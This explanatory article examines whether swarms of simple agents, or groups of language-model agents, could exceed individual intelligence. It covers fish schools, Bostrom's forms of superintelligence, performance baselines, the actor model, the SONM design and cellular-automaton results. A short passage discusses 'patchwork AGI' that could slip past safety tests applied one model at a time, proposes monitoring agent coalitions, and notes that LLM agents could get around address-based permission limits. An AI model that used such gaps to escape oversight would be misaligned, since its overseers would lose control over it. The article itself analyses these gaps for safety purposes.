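# Swarm superintelligence and actor systems: whether many simple agents can be more intelligent than any individual

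## What is claimed, and what a collective has to beat

Swarm superintelligence is the hypothesis that a very large number of simple agents, each following a few fixed rules and exchanging messages only with its neighbours, could form a system far more intelligent than any individual. It combines research on animal groups and robot swarms, whose members are not clever, with the idea from thinking about machine intelligence that a well-organised collective is one way to exceed human ability. A related proposal is to describe such collectives as actor systems, in which each unit only reacts to messages.

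Golden shiners, small freshwater fish that school and prefer the dark, show the basic effect on a modest scale. Princeton University's *The effective collective* (2013) describes an experiment in which Andrew Berdahl, Iain Couzin and their colleagues put between one and 256 shiners in a tank. The light faded from bright edges to a dark centre. The whole pattern moved, and small dark patches wandered through it at random. A shiner swims faster in bright light and slower in shade, but on its own it does not necessarily turn towards the darker side. In a school, the fish on the shaded side slow down and their neighbours turn towards them, so the whole school moves into the dark and follows it as it shifts, although no fish works out which way the light is fading. The school's advantage kept growing up to 256 fish. According to the University of Bristol's release, also titled *The effective collective*,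 individual fish did not have to behave any differently in the larger groups.

### Swarms, simple agents and language-model agents

A swarm is a large group of agents that coordinate by local interaction, without a central controller. In the classic cases the members are simple agents, each with little memory, a few fixed rules and only local information. A standard example is the simulated birds in Boids, a program Craig Reynolds wrote in 1986. Each bird steers away from neighbours that are too close, matches its neighbours' average heading and moves towards the middle of the group. These rules produce a convincing flock. The flock, like the shiners' sense of direction, is a case of emergence, in which interaction among the members gives the whole a property that no member has. Members can also coordinate without meeting. Ants do this by stigmergy, which means leaving marks in their surroundings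 that guide other ants. One ant lays a trail of pheromone, and later ants follow the trail and add to it.

The phrase "without a central controller" is vague. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) allowed one unit to broadcast the same signal to all the others, but to send few or no separate instructions to individual units. They also required a "world utility", a function that scores the behaviour of the whole system. A capitalist economy has no such function built in, so the analyst has to supply one, such as average gross domestic product. A school of fish has none either, so how intelligent it looks depends on what the analyst chooses to score.

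Gerardo Beni and Jing Wang introduced the phrase "swarm intelligence" in 1989, in work on cellular robots. Blum and Gross (2015) also trace it to Beni and his colleagues. Beni and Wang had in mind autonomous, unsynchronised robots, none of them intelligent, that cooperate on a global task. The phrase soon covered much more. Corne, Reynolds and Bonabeau, in *Swarm Intelligence*, note the "perhaps confusing variety" of computational techniques that people associate with it. Casadei (2023), in *Artificial Collective Intelligence Engineering*, reserves "swarm" for insect-like collectives and "robot swarm" for large numbers of simple robots, and classifies any system of interacting agents, simple or not, as a multi-agent system.

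Developers now also use "swarm" for groups of language-model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses actions and uses tools. These agents are not simple, since a single one can read a contract or write software on its own. Companies already run them in groups of up to 10,000, the number that worked on one mathematical proof. Many of these groups contain a coordinating agent that assigns each of the others a different task, an arrangement that Wolpert and Tumer would have called centralised.

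### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The most widely used terms for the claim come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) reproduces his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform "any current cognitive system" across a wide range of very general fields.

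Bostrom counts groups among the "current cognitive systems" that a collective superintelligence must outperform. According to *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of the assumptions behind talk of human-level AI, his examples of collectives include firms, gossip networks, academic communities, countries and humankind. A new collective therefore has to outdo existing institutions by a wide margin. A swarm that was only somewhat more intelligent than one person would roughly match a good committee. Bostrom also ties the threshold to the present, so today's scientific community does not qualify just because it would have astonished an observer in 1700.

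Bostrom says a collective superintelligence may be loosely integrated, like a civilisation with very good communications, or so tightly integrated that it is hard to tell from a single mind. He contrasts the internet as the backbone of a "loosely integrated collective superintelligence" with the internet as housing for "an emerging unified super-intellect" in a passage on whether the internet might "wake up", reprinted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom's*. He does not assume that more collective intelligence makes a society wiser or better off.

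The three forms suit different work. *Superintelligence 5*, a post from a 2014 reading group on the book, summarises Bostrom's view that collectives do best on tasks that divide into parts their members can complete in parallel, and that collectives can improve by adding members or organising the existing ones better. He holds that each form could in time build the others, so all three have the same indirect reach, though their direct reach differs.

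### Four baselines

People who claim that a group is "smarter" usually don't say what it is smarter than. There are four common benchmarks, and some are far harder to beat than others.

The easiest standard for a collective to beat is its average member. Its best member is usually harder to beat. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, uses this harder standard to describe the wisdom of crowds, writing that the average of many independent estimates is typically more accurate than the estimate of any individual in the group. Casadei makes the same comparison when he writes of collective effects that go far beyond what the smartest individuals can do.

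A third baseline is one agent with the same total resources, whether computation, time or information. *Superintelligence 5* argues briefly that a collective should usually do worse than this agent. A collective needs a task that divides into parallel pieces, has to communicate, and cannot finish any single piece as fast as a proportionately faster individual could. Someone who thought ten times faster would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching together would find it only a little sooner than one. The post mentions as a counterexample that groups contain people with varied knowledge and approaches, but discounts it because a single fast thinker could also try varied approaches one after another. The argument is sound if the faster individual is available, but an ant cannot be made to run ten thousand times faster, and past a certain point computer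 hardware is also easier to multiply than to speed up. Information can also be scattered over a wide area, in which case one fast agent has to wait for it to arrive.

The last of the four baselines is the best human performance across many domains, and it is the only one that bears directly on superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets this baseline at the performance of hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. An artificial superintelligence, as the report uses the term, reliably outperforms such groups on virtually every kind of task, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because with unlimited tools they could first build a superintelligence and then give it the problem.

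An invented example shows how far apart the baselines are. Suppose five agents each answer a hundred yes-or-no forecasting questions and get 50, 55, 60, 65 and 80 right. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote will get about 72 right. Suppose the median agent, which got 60, gets 76 when given all five agents' computing time. Suppose also that the test is widened to ten domains in which the best human experts average 90, and that the five agents are useless at everything except forecasting.

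| Baseline | Score to beat | Group's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average member | 62 | 72 | Passes |
| Best member | 80 | 72 | Fails |
| One agent with equal resources | 76 | 72 | Fails |
| Best human performance, averaged over ten domains | 90 | 7 | Fails |

An announcement that the group had beaten its members by ten points would be true, but it would be almost no evidence of superintelligence. A better voting rule does not help much. The best rule for independent votes of this kind weights each one by the natural logarithm of the voter's odds of being right. That weight is 1.39 for the strongest agent and 1.23 for the other four combined, so the strongest agent always decides the vote and the group can at best match its 80%.

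How well the shiners do also depends on the baseline. A school finds the dark more reliably than a lone shiner does, so it beats its average member and, in effect, its best one. *Collective gradient sensing in fish schools* (Puckett, Pokhrel and Giannini, 2018) compared shiners with rummy nose tetras, an unrelated species. The researchers filmed schools of 16, 32, 64 and 128 fish under a moving light pattern, with five five-minute trials for each species and school size. The tetras did better. A tetra's changes of speed and direction followed the slope of the light more closely than the positions of its neighbours, while a shiner's followed its neighbours. The researchers concluded that a tetra can sense the slope by itself.

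So a modest improvement in the individual outdid the shiners' collective method, although the comparison is imperfect. Tetras are smaller and pack about twice as densely, so more of the school fits inside the dark spot, and the experiment included no lone tetras. It also did not reproduce the 2013 team's finding that shiners perform better in larger groups. Puckett and colleagues attribute this to their somewhat larger fish, because a big school of them does not fit inside a dark spot of fixed radius. In their simulations, individual sensing helped large groups less than small ones.

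### Two questions that people run together

Whether simple agents can add up to general intelligence is a separate question from whether many copies of an already capable model can add up to superintelligence. Both kinds of group are now called swarms, so people often cite evidence about one in arguments about the other.

Simple agents have no general ability of their own, so a swarm's general ability would have to come entirely from how its agents interact. Ant colonies that find short paths to food show that interaction can produce one ability, using rules shaped by evolution. Whether it can produce thousands, including abilities nobody planned for, is an open question. The human brain is some evidence that it can, since no nerve cell is intelligent, but evolution and years of learning have set the connections between the brain's cells, and a loose swarm starts without such connections.

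Each copy of a capable model can already work on many kinds of problems, but it is uncertain how much adding more copies improves performance. If a thousand copies solve a problem that one copy failed to solve, the success may be due mostly to the model's own ability or to the thousand attempts, and ants have neither advantage. If the copies do no better than one because they all make the same mistakes, that is evidence against groups of copies, but hardly against a swarm whose members don't form opinions at all.

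Genewein and colleagues consider collectives of capable members. They start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and imagine millions or billions of instances, each running orders of magnitude faster than today. They find it hard to argue that this would fall short of superintelligence. They may well be right, but the thought experiment increases speed and number at once, so it doesn't show how much the number contributes. Elsewhere they treat it as an open research question how much more identical language models can achieve as a group than separately, and they observe that the gains in today's AI collectives often come from working in parallel, with little real specialisation.

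A middle case between ants and AGIs is a group whose members are capable at some tasks but not others. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that individually fall short of it. Its example is a financial report. One agent delegates the work, another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, a fourth runs code to analyse the trend, and the first then writes the summary. The paper concludes that the group can do financial analysis although no member can. That is true of the agents as described, but partly because the tools are divided among them, and a single agent with all four might produce the same report. The example shows the group outperforming its best member, but doesn't test it against a single agent with equal resources.

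For catastrophic risk, though, the best-member baseline may matter most. Developers mostly test and safeguard AI systems one at a time. If a group can have a dangerous capability that no member has, it could be dangerous even when every member passes its tests, whether or not a single larger system could do the same. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people might not recognise a patchwork AGI at first. It could build up slowly as agents gain skills, or arrive suddenly when someone introduces a better method of dividing tasks among existing agents. They propose monitoring the groups themselves, by tracking the hardest tasks that coalitions of agents can complete and watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

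## Swarms described as systems of actors

The actor model describes which members of a group of agents can affect which others, which is the starting point for monitoring the group or explaining what it can do. Computer scientists developed the model in the 1970s for concurrent programs, whose parts run at the same time. Its basic unit, the actor, responds to messages and has no view of the whole system, so it resembles an ant or a simple robot. Mark Burgin of the University of California, Los Angeles later extended the model from programs to systems of any kind.

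### What an actor can do

Hewitt, Bishop and Steiger (1973), in *A Universal Modular ACTOR Formalism for Artificial Intelligence*, set out to build AI programs from a single kind of part, the actor. In this formalism, numbers, lists, databases and running processes are all actors, and they all work by sending messages. The name comes from the theatre, where an actor plays a role on cue, following a script. One motive was that processors were becoming cheap enough to run many at once. Hewitt and his colleagues thought this would lead to a "swarm of bees" style of programming, sixteen years before Beni and Wang wrote of swarm intelligence.

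The usual summary of the model comes from a later paper, *Actor Model of Computation* (Hewitt, 2010). When a message arrives, an actor can simultaneously send messages to actors whose addresses it has, create new actors, and determine how it will handle the next message. Email is an everyday example, in which accounts are the actors and email addresses are their addresses.

An actor keeps track of its state by setting how it will handle the next message. Suppose an actor represents a bank account holding €6. When it receives a request to withdraw €1, it pays out and handles the next message as an account holding €5. Other actors can send it requests but can't change the balance directly.

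An actor can send messages only to addresses it holds. *Laws for Communicating Parallel Processes* (Hewitt and Baker, 1977) calls the actors at those addresses the actor's acquaintances. A new actor starts with some of the addresses available to its creator at the time. It can then gain addresses from the messages it receives and the actors it creates, and it can drop any address it holds. The network of which actors can reach which others therefore changes as the system runs.

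This rule excludes broadcasting. Hewitt and Baker argue that "every actor" has no definite meaning in a system that keeps creating actors and has no overall state, so no actor can send a message to all the others. Wolpert and Tumer's definition of a collective, however, allowed one unit to send the same signal to everybody. In an actor system, such a signal would have to spread from acquaintance to acquaintance.

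Messages are asynchronous, so the sender does not wait for the receiver. Earlier models involved the sender in the transfer, for example by making it place each message in a buffer or channel. Hewitt separated the two so that an actor could send a message and carry on working. If it needs an answer, it includes an address for the reply, which may be its own or another actor's. This suits systems whose parts are far apart or run at different speeds. Hewitt and Baker meant their laws to hold both for processes on one chip and for those on different planets.

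A drawback of actor systems is that two messages sent to the same actor can arrive in either order. The actor processes them one at a time. If an account holds €1 and two requests for €1 are on their way, the first to arrive gets the money, and nothing in the program determines which that will be. Hewitt and Baker assume that every message eventually arrives, but they set no limit on how long it takes.

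### Why there is no global state

Hewitt and Baker describe a computation as a set of events, each being the arrival of one message at one actor. Most other descriptions list the successive states of the whole machine. One event comes before another if a chain of causes leads from it to the other, and if no chain connects them, neither comes first. A link in the chain can be a message that an actor sent because of an earlier message, or the order in which two messages reached the same actor. An actor's creation also comes before any message it receives.

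In one example, actor F splits a calculation into two parts and sends one to G1 and the other to G2, with instructions to send their answers to a new actor, H. H combines the two answers and sends off the result. Both answers come before the result, but the steps inside G1 have no order relative to the steps inside G2, so there is no fact about how far G2 had got when G1 was halfway through.

Hewitt and colleagues had summed up the principle in 1973 as "Global state considered harmful." Defining a program by the state of the entire system requires defining simultaneity for all its parts and specifying everything that a small local change leaves alone. It also makes proofs harder. A common alternative is to consider every order in which the steps of separate processes could interleave, but two processes of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and nearly all of these differ only in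 ways that don't affect the result. Hewitt and Baker aimed to make design and proof more convenient, since by their own argument a serial computer can simulate any computation that obeys their laws.

### Burgin's System Actor Model

Burgin (2017), in *Systems, Actors and Agents*, objected that the usual models of multi-agent systems assume, often implicitly, that the whole system shares one clock. Many real systems have no such clock, and computer scientists have proved that under some conditions separate clocks cannot be synchronised. The actor model does not require a shared clock, so Burgin extended it beyond computing. His actors can be people, cells, molecules, companies or characters in a novel, and they can act in any way, whereas in his account Hewitt's actors only create other actors, send messages and receive them.

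The starting point is an environment E, a system made up of interacting systems. Those interacting systems are the actors in E. Burgin describes each one by a name and five components:

A = (Rel, Act, Trn; React, Proact)

Rel is the set of the actor's properties and its relations with others. Act contains the actions it can take, and Trn contains the actions that others can direct at it. React is a function from Trn to Act that gives the actor's responses to what others do, such as answering an email. Proact is a function from Rel to Act that gives the actions arising from the actor's own condition, such as doing a favour for someone because they are a friend. Either function can be multivalued, so the same input can lead to several possible actions.

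An actor's memory belongs in Rel, as a relation between the actor and stored data, and the actor changes it by acting on itself. A response often depends on both what has just happened and the actor's condition. For these cases, Burgin merges the two functions into one that takes a pair, an incoming action and a property or relation, and returns an action. He calls an actor behaviourally primitive if its reactions depend only on the input, as in a machine with a single internal state, and behaviourally automatic if they also depend on its condition.

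Each actor A has a list of forward acquaintances, FAcq(A), and a list of backward acquaintances, BAcq(A). Three axioms govern messages:

- Axiom SM: A can send messages to C if C is in FAcq(A), and cannot if C is not.
- Axiom RM: A can receive messages from C if C is in BAcq(A), and cannot if C is not.
- Connectivity axiom CA: C is in FAcq(A) exactly when A is in BAcq(C).

Without the connectivity axiom, A might be able to send to C even though C could not receive from A. Burgin calls an acquaintance on both lists a friend, and the connectivity axiom makes friendship mutual. He also states a converse, that the axiom holds in any environment where all acquaintances are friends, but this is false as stated. If A has C on both its lists and C's lists are empty, then all acquaintances are friends, yet A can send to C and C cannot receive from A. The error is harmless if one assumes the axiom.

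Burgin says that the lists can change as the actors operate but gives no rule for the changes. Hewitt and Baker give one, so their model is narrower and allows firmer predictions about which actors can come to influence which others.

An actor is compound if some of its parts are also actors, and structurally primitive if none are. This depends on the scale of the model, so a person is primitive in a model of society and compound in a model of biology. Rank indicates an actor's level. A proper part has a lower rank than the whole, and the environment has the highest rank. Actors of different ranks can interact in one environment, as individuals, organisations and countries do.

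Time is local, so different parts of a system can have their own time scales. Some systems also have a global time, or can establish one by synchronising their parts, but the others have no global state, for the same reason as in Hewitt's model. Burgin calls two events sequential if one starts after the other ends, parallel if they overlap in time, and concurrent if their times are independent or nobody can compare them. His proposition that temporal dependence is transitive, so that if one event depends on a second and the second on a third, the first depends on the third, is also false on the natural reading of his definition. The calculation with G1 and G2 is a counterexample, because the timing of each answer constrains the timing of H's result, but the two answers can come in either order. Any swarm that pools independent contributions has the same structure, so this mistake matters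 more for swarms than the one about friends.

### Why "actor" and not "agent"

In ordinary usage, and in economics and political science, an agent acts on behalf of somebody else, the principal. Burgin chose the word "actor" to avoid that implication. Every multi-agent system can then be described as a system of actors, but many systems of actors contain no agents in his sense. He compares actors to functions in general, and agents to functions that a computer can calculate.

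The choice of actors over agents was also practical. Definitions of an agent usually require sensors and some means of acting, and often autonomy, but an actor needs none of these. In a resource management problem, for example, each resource can be an actor, even if it senses nothing and a central authority controls it. This is useful for describing stigmergy, in which a patch of pheromone matters as much as the ants.

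*A Systematic Approach to Autonomous Agents* (Dodig-Crnkovic and Burgin, 2024) treats artificial agents as advanced tools that work more or less independently of the people who delegated agency to them. It also accepts a broader definition, under which anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them is an agent. Research on swarms generally uses the word in this broader sense, in which calling an ant an agent does not imply that it acts on someone else's behalf.

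### Ants at a fork

A simple invented ant colony shows what the notation can and cannot express. A path from the nest splits into a short branch and a long one, both leading to the same food. Each branch starts with a patch of ground that can hold pheromone, and the patches are actors, as are the ants. An ant returning with food adds pheromone to the patch on the branch it used, and an ant setting out tends to choose the branch that smells stronger.

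| Component | Ant | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Rel | Its position, whether it has food, the smells it has just met | Its strength, which ants are on it |
| Act | Take the short branch, take the long branch, pick up food, add pheromone | Give off a smell, grow stronger, fade |
| Trn | A smell from a patch | An ant's arrival, a deposit of pheromone |
| React | After smelling both patches, take one of the branches | After an arrival, give off a smell; after a deposit, grow stronger |
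| Proact | When carrying food back, add pheromone | When the strength is above zero, fade |

The ant meets the two smells one after the other, so it has to remember the first when it meets the second. That makes it behaviourally automatic in Burgin's terms. An ant that always turned down a branch at the first trace of pheromone would be closer to behaviourally primitive.

When an ant reaches the fork, both patches join both of its acquaintance lists, and it joins theirs. Two ants that never meet are not acquaintances, but one can still influence the other through a patch, because the patch is a forward acquaintance of the first ant and the second ant later becomes a forward acquaintance of the patch. In Burgin's notation, stigmergy is a path of influence from ant to ant that always runs through an actor in the surroundings.

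The ant example is harder to express under Hewitt's stricter rules, because an actor cannot get another actor's address by moving near it. Some other actor has to supply the address. The ground must therefore be modeled as a network of actors, and the patch an ant is leaving must send the ant the addresses of the patches ahead.

The patch resembles one of the simplest actors in Hewitt and Baker's paper, the cell. A cell holds one value and accepts two kinds of message, a request for the value and an instruction to replace it. A patch that worked exactly like this would lose pheromone if two ants both read a strength of 3 and then each told it to store 4, because the total should be 5. The patch must therefore accept an "add one" message and do the addition itself. Deposits can then arrive in any order and give the same total, a property that Hewitt calls quasi-commutativity. His example is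 an account with €6 that ends with €3 after withdrawals of €1 and €2, in either order. An ant that smells the patch between two deposits will still get a different reading from one that comes after both.

Suppose the round trip takes two minutes by the short branch and four by the long one. One ant sets out along each branch at the same time, and each adds one unit of pheromone when it gets back to the fork. A third ant reaches the fork after three minutes and smells one unit on the short branch and none on the long one. Let its chance of taking the short branch be (1 + s)/(2 + s + l), where s and l are the units of pheromone on the short and long branches. Before any deposits the chance was 1/2, and now it is 2/3. If more ants follow, they will tend to strengthen the short branch's trail further.

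This depends on two facts that are missing from the notation: the odds and the ants' speed. React is multivalued, so it records that the ant may take either branch, but it doesn't record the 2/3 probability. The short branch gains its lead because ants return from it sooner, but Hewitt and Baker's model represents only the order of events. Their laws allow a history in which the ant from the long branch gets back first, and the third ant would then have only a 1/3 chance of taking the short branch. Burgin's model allows actions to last for different lengths of time, but each duration belongs to some actor's local time. Predicting which branch will win requires the added assumption that all ants walk at about the same pace.

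The colony is a compound actor of higher rank than the ants. Its Act includes bringing in food by the short branch and by the long one. Its Trn includes new food appearing at the end of the path, or a twig falling across a branch. Its React might record that traffic moves to the long branch after a twig blocks the short one. The modeller decides whether the patches belong to the colony. If they do, the pheromone is the colony's memory; otherwise, its only memory of the route is whatever the ants have, and it reads the route off the ground each time.

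Burgin's model does not show how intelligence could emerge from simple parts, because it has no step from the reactions of ants and patches to the reactions of the colony. An observer has to watch the colony and write its React down. Burgin defines compositions of actions, but his theorems about them are modest (for example, that combining one actor's external actions gives another external action). Forty years earlier, Hewitt and Baker noticed a similar gap. They pointed out that a modeller can treat an actor as one unit or, in finer detail, as a group of smaller actors working on a request, and suggested that somebody might develop a theory connecting the two levels.

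### SONM, a design for decentralised superintelligence

In *Multi-agent systems and decentralized artificial superintelligence*, Ponomarev and Voronkov (2017) proposed building a collective intelligence from existing technology. They describe themselves as founders of SONM, a planned market where computer owners would sell computing power. Their idea of an agent draws partly on the actor model. They cite Gul Agha's 1986 book on actors for the view that an agent is a process that has its own state and exchanges messages.

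Ponomarev and Voronkov start from two kinds of system that they consider incomplete. Their example of the first is BOINC, a platform from the University of California, Berkeley, that lets volunteers lend their computers to large calculations. A central server hands out the pieces and collects the results. BOINC can handle a very wide range of work, but they see its dependence on the server as a serious drawback. The second kind is a swarm, such as the miners who maintain a blockchain, a shared ledger with no central keeper. Each miner follows its own incentives without supervision.

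The paper acknowledges that a swarm can solve only "a very narrow range of tasks", because all of its agents perform the same operation at the same moment. It also says that these agents cannot manage complex organisation, planning, data analysis or tasks whose steps must follow one another. The explanation about identical operations fits miners better than swarms in general, since miners all try guesses at the same kind of puzzle, while some ants in a colony can carry food as others look for it. The point about planning applies more widely, because an agent that only reacts to its immediate surroundings has no representation of a later step. The paper mentions only that such reactions sometimes solve complex problems anyway.

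SONM would combine the two. The owner of a "hub" puts payment tokens into a contract on Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs, and enters the hub in a public register. The hub announces itself on a peer-to-peer channel. Software on a miner's computer compares the announcement with the register, checks that the hub has enough money and pays regularly, and asks other miners about the hub's reputation. If the results are satisfactory, the miner can join. The hub divides a customer's job into tasks and distributes them with BOINC's tools. In one version of the design, miners working on the same task compare short fingerprints of their results. If the fingerprints don't match, the hub holds back payment and checks the results itself.

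This design decentralises the market more than the problem-solving. Miners and customers are free to choose a hub, but within a job the hub is a central controller that divides the work and assembles the answer, much as BOINC's server does. SONM was to supply the list of trusted hubs at first, with miners taking it over later. The ability to plan a complicated task, which the paper describes as missing in swarms, comes from the centralised part of the design.

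The paper has "superintelligence" in its title but never defines it. The abstract sketches a route in which the market learns to match software with hardware efficiently and then grows into a general intelligence made of single-purpose AI programs, but the paper describes no mechanism for the second step. It ends by promising a system that could solve "absolutely any problems with virtually unlimited power", provided that the hubs have the appropriate application. A customer could ask for a forecast of the dollar's exchange rate or a drawing of a three-storey Japanese house. If somebody has already written a program that forecasts exchange rates well, SONM could run it on many computers, perhaps cheaply, but it would not supply the program. The paper also does not compare the collective with its best member or with a single large computer, so it offers no evidence that the collective would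 be more intelligent.

### Describing a collective and scoring it

Burgin's paper makes no claim about superintelligence, and its model has no measure of performance, so the model alone can't show that a swarm is intelligent. If early chance deposits lead the colony at the fork to settle on the long branch and stay there, that colony fits the model as well as one that finds the short branch. Its ants have the same five components and obey the same axioms, and the colony still ranks above them.

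The model is also extremely general. Burgin offers a modelling axiom under which every object in the domain counts as an actor. He also introduces the closed actor, which neither sends nor receives messages, so that tables, chairs and mountains can qualify. This breadth makes it easy to include pheromone patches, but it also means that showing something is a system of actors establishes almost nothing about its abilities.

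Four of Burgin's ten open problems are to develop formal accounts of actors' tasks, obligations, norms and values. Others concern the results and consequences of actions. Comparing a collective with its members requires at least a task and a result. For the ants, one could add these by hand, for instance by counting the food brought home per hour. One could then compare the collective with an average ant, the best ant or a single larger forager, but the axioms would provide none of the evidence.

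After choosing a score, a designer still has to find rules that make the swarm maximise it. Wolpert and Tumer, whose "world utility" is a score of this kind, observed in 1999 that swarm research had no general framework for making a swarm maximise any given utility function. The ant colony's rules work for finding short paths, but proving theorems would require different ones. For general intelligence, even the choice of score is disputed. *Intelligence as information processing* (2021) begins by observing that intelligence has no agreed definition, which makes it problematic to ask simply whether brains, swarms or computers have it.

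A defender of the actor approach could reply that interaction is the right thing to study. Lutskanov (2026), in *Epistemic Stigmergy*, argues that intelligent behaviour may require complex interaction but no internal complexity, citing stigmergy in insects and people as evidence. If that is right, a precise language for interaction is worth having even before anyone agrees on a score. Burgin gives an example in which the pattern of connections affects performance. A cellular automaton is a grid of identical simple machines, each of which exchanges information only with its neighbours. Researchers have proved that such automata are more efficient in the hyperbolic plane, a curved geometry, than on an ordinary flat grid, even though the cells are equally simple. In the hyperbolic plane, the number of cells within a given number of steps grows exponentially, so a cell can reach many more others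 quickly. The language of actors can express the difference between the two networks through acquaintance lists, but the efficiency result comes from the theory of cellular automata.

The actor model does not require its members to be simple. Hewitt and colleagues wrote that each actor is computationally universal on its own. Three years later, in *Viewing Control Structures as Patterns of Passing Messages*, Hewitt (1976) described the goal as effective problem-solving by a society of experts. He hoped for a framework for discussing parallel versus serial processing and central versus decentralised control. Because experts are individually capable, such a society is closer to a group of language-model agents than to an ant colony. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also treats these two kinds of group separately.

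Dodig-Crnkovic and Burgin's classification helps to draw this line within the theory. It sorts agents by criteria including how they process information, how they interact and how much they learn. The ant at the fork is a reflex agent, which reacts to changes around it and has at most a little memory. A language-model agent can use inference and prediction. The 2024 paper reserves the word "proactive" for agents that anticipate what will happen and organise their activity around the prediction. An ant that lays pheromone because it is carrying food performs a proaction in the sense of Burgin's 2017 model, but it isn't proactive in the 2024 sense because it doesn't anticipate anything.

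### Actors in working software

Programmers have used the actor model more than swarm theorists have. The programming language Erlang is built around actors, and the Akka toolkit adds them to another language, Scala. *Actor-based Designs for Distributed Self-organisation Programming* applies Akka to systems in which large-scale order arises from local activity, such as robot swarms and networks of household or industrial devices. It uses Akka because Scala also hosts ScaFi, a language for aggregate programming. In aggregate programming, the developer writes one program for the whole collective, and every device runs it repeatedly on its own readings and its neighbours' latest messages.

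The actor model fits such a swarm closely. Each device can be an actor whose acquaintances are the devices within radio range. When a neighbour sends a message, the device updates what it has stored about that neighbour, and a message from a timer starts the next round of computation. No device needs the state of the whole network, and a device that joins late only has to exchange addresses with those nearby. The developer still has to find rules that produce the desired pattern and check them by running or simulating the swarm.

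Language-model agents suit the actor model for a different reason. A call to a language model may take anywhere from a second to several minutes, so an agent that had to wait for each reply would spend much of its time idle. Microsoft used actors for the core of AutoGen, its open-source framework for building groups of such agents. An agent's conversation history is its private state, and tools, databases and human reviewers can also be actors. A coordinating agent that assigns all the tasks is an actor with a long list of acquaintances, so actor software can run a centralised group as easily as a swarm.

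Developers can also use addresses to limit what agents can do. In Hewitt's model, an actor that lacks the payment system's address cannot order a payment, whatever instructions it receives. Hewitt calls it a delicate point whether an actor can make up an address, and suggests encryption and signatures to prevent this. The danger is greater for a language-model agent with internet access, which can guess a web address or find one in a document. The limit then holds only if the payment system also checks who sent the request.

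Hewitt and Baker assumed that every message arrives, but in his 2010 version of the actor model Hewitt promised only best efforts to deliver it. An actor that makes a request gets either a response or an error notice, and it may get an error even though the other actor carried out the request. If an agent asks for the payment of an invoice, gets an error and tries again, the company may pay twice. The usual remedy is to number each request, so that the payment system can recognise the second one as a repeat. Testing is also harder because messages can arrive in a different order on each run, so a group of agents may complete a job correctly a hundred times and then fail because one reply came early.

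## Mathematical results on what many weak parts can do together

Several theorems show how much simplified collectives can achieve, which the actor model does not. They cover computing power, reliability, voting, search and speed. Each compares the collective with its average member, its best member or a single agent, and none concerns the best human performance.

### A universal computer made of one-bit cells

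The gap between what each part can do and what the whole can do is especially wide in cellular automata. One of these, Rule 110, is a single row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. All the cells update at the same moment, and each cell's new value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. A cell holding 0 copies its right-hand neighbour. A cell holding 1 changes to 0 if both neighbours also hold 1, and otherwise stays the same. If a row of 0s contains a single 1, the five cells ending at that 1 go from 00001 to 00011, then 00111, 01101 and 11111.

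Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can run any program a computer can run. *A Computation in a Cellular Automaton Collider Rule 110* (2016) dates his result to 1998, after researchers had spent thirty years finding simpler and simpler universal automata.

Cook's proof uses a cyclic tag system, a simple machine that *Complexity Analysis in Cyclic Tag System Emulated by Rule 110* (2013) describes. It has a tape of 0s and 1s and a fixed list of strings. At each step it deletes the first symbol. If that symbol was a 1, it adds the current string to the end of the tape; if it was a 0, it adds nothing. It then moves to the next string, cycling through the list. With the strings 11, 10 and an empty string, a tape that begins as 1 becomes 11, then 110, then 10, then 011. Such systems can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical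 model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. In Rule 110, small patterns called gliders travel along the row. Cook used groups of gliders as symbols and arranged their collisions to carry out the deletions and additions. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), the delay is polynomial, meaning that the number of Rule 110 steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of steps in the original computation.

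Cook's proof depends on an infinite row of cells, with repeating patterns filling both ends. The cells' pattern is their only memory, so it has to hold everything the computation needs. A row of 20 cells has about a million possible patterns, so within about a million steps it must repeat one, and then it loops forever. A laptop is also finite, but it has so many possible states that the limit rarely matters.

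Rule 110 easily beats the best-member baseline, since a single cell can do almost nothing. It has no advantage over one agent with equal resources, because an ordinary processor with enough memory for the row can update the cells one by one. Universality is also common; even a cheap phone has it. Cook's theorem implies that a system of simple parts can be intelligent if a computer program can be. But somebody would have to write that program into the starting row, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a swarm to find it.

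### What anonymous agents can compute

Each cell in Rule 110 has a fixed place in the row, whereas ants and fish move around and meet different neighbours. Population protocols model this mixing. In *The Computational Power of Population Protocols*, Angluin, Aspnes and colleagues study agents that have a few possible states and no identities. The agents meet in pairs, and both may change state according to a table of rules that is the same for any population size. To answer a yes-or-no question about their starting states, all the agents must eventually hold the right answer and never change it. They can meet in any fair order, which roughly means that an outcome that always remains possible must eventually happen. Random meetings are fair with probability 1.

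Majority voting is a standard example. *Population Protocols over Ordered Agents* (Blondin, Cadilhac and colleagues, 2026) gives a four-state protocol that determines whether A has more votes than B. Below, a capital letter marks an agent whose vote still counts, and a small letter marks one that only holds an opinion. Every agent starts with a capital letter.

| Meeting | Result | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
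| A and B | a and b | Opposing votes cancel |
| A and b | A and a | A remaining vote spreads its opinion |
| B and a | B and b | A remaining vote spreads its opinion |
| a and b | b and b | A tie goes to B |

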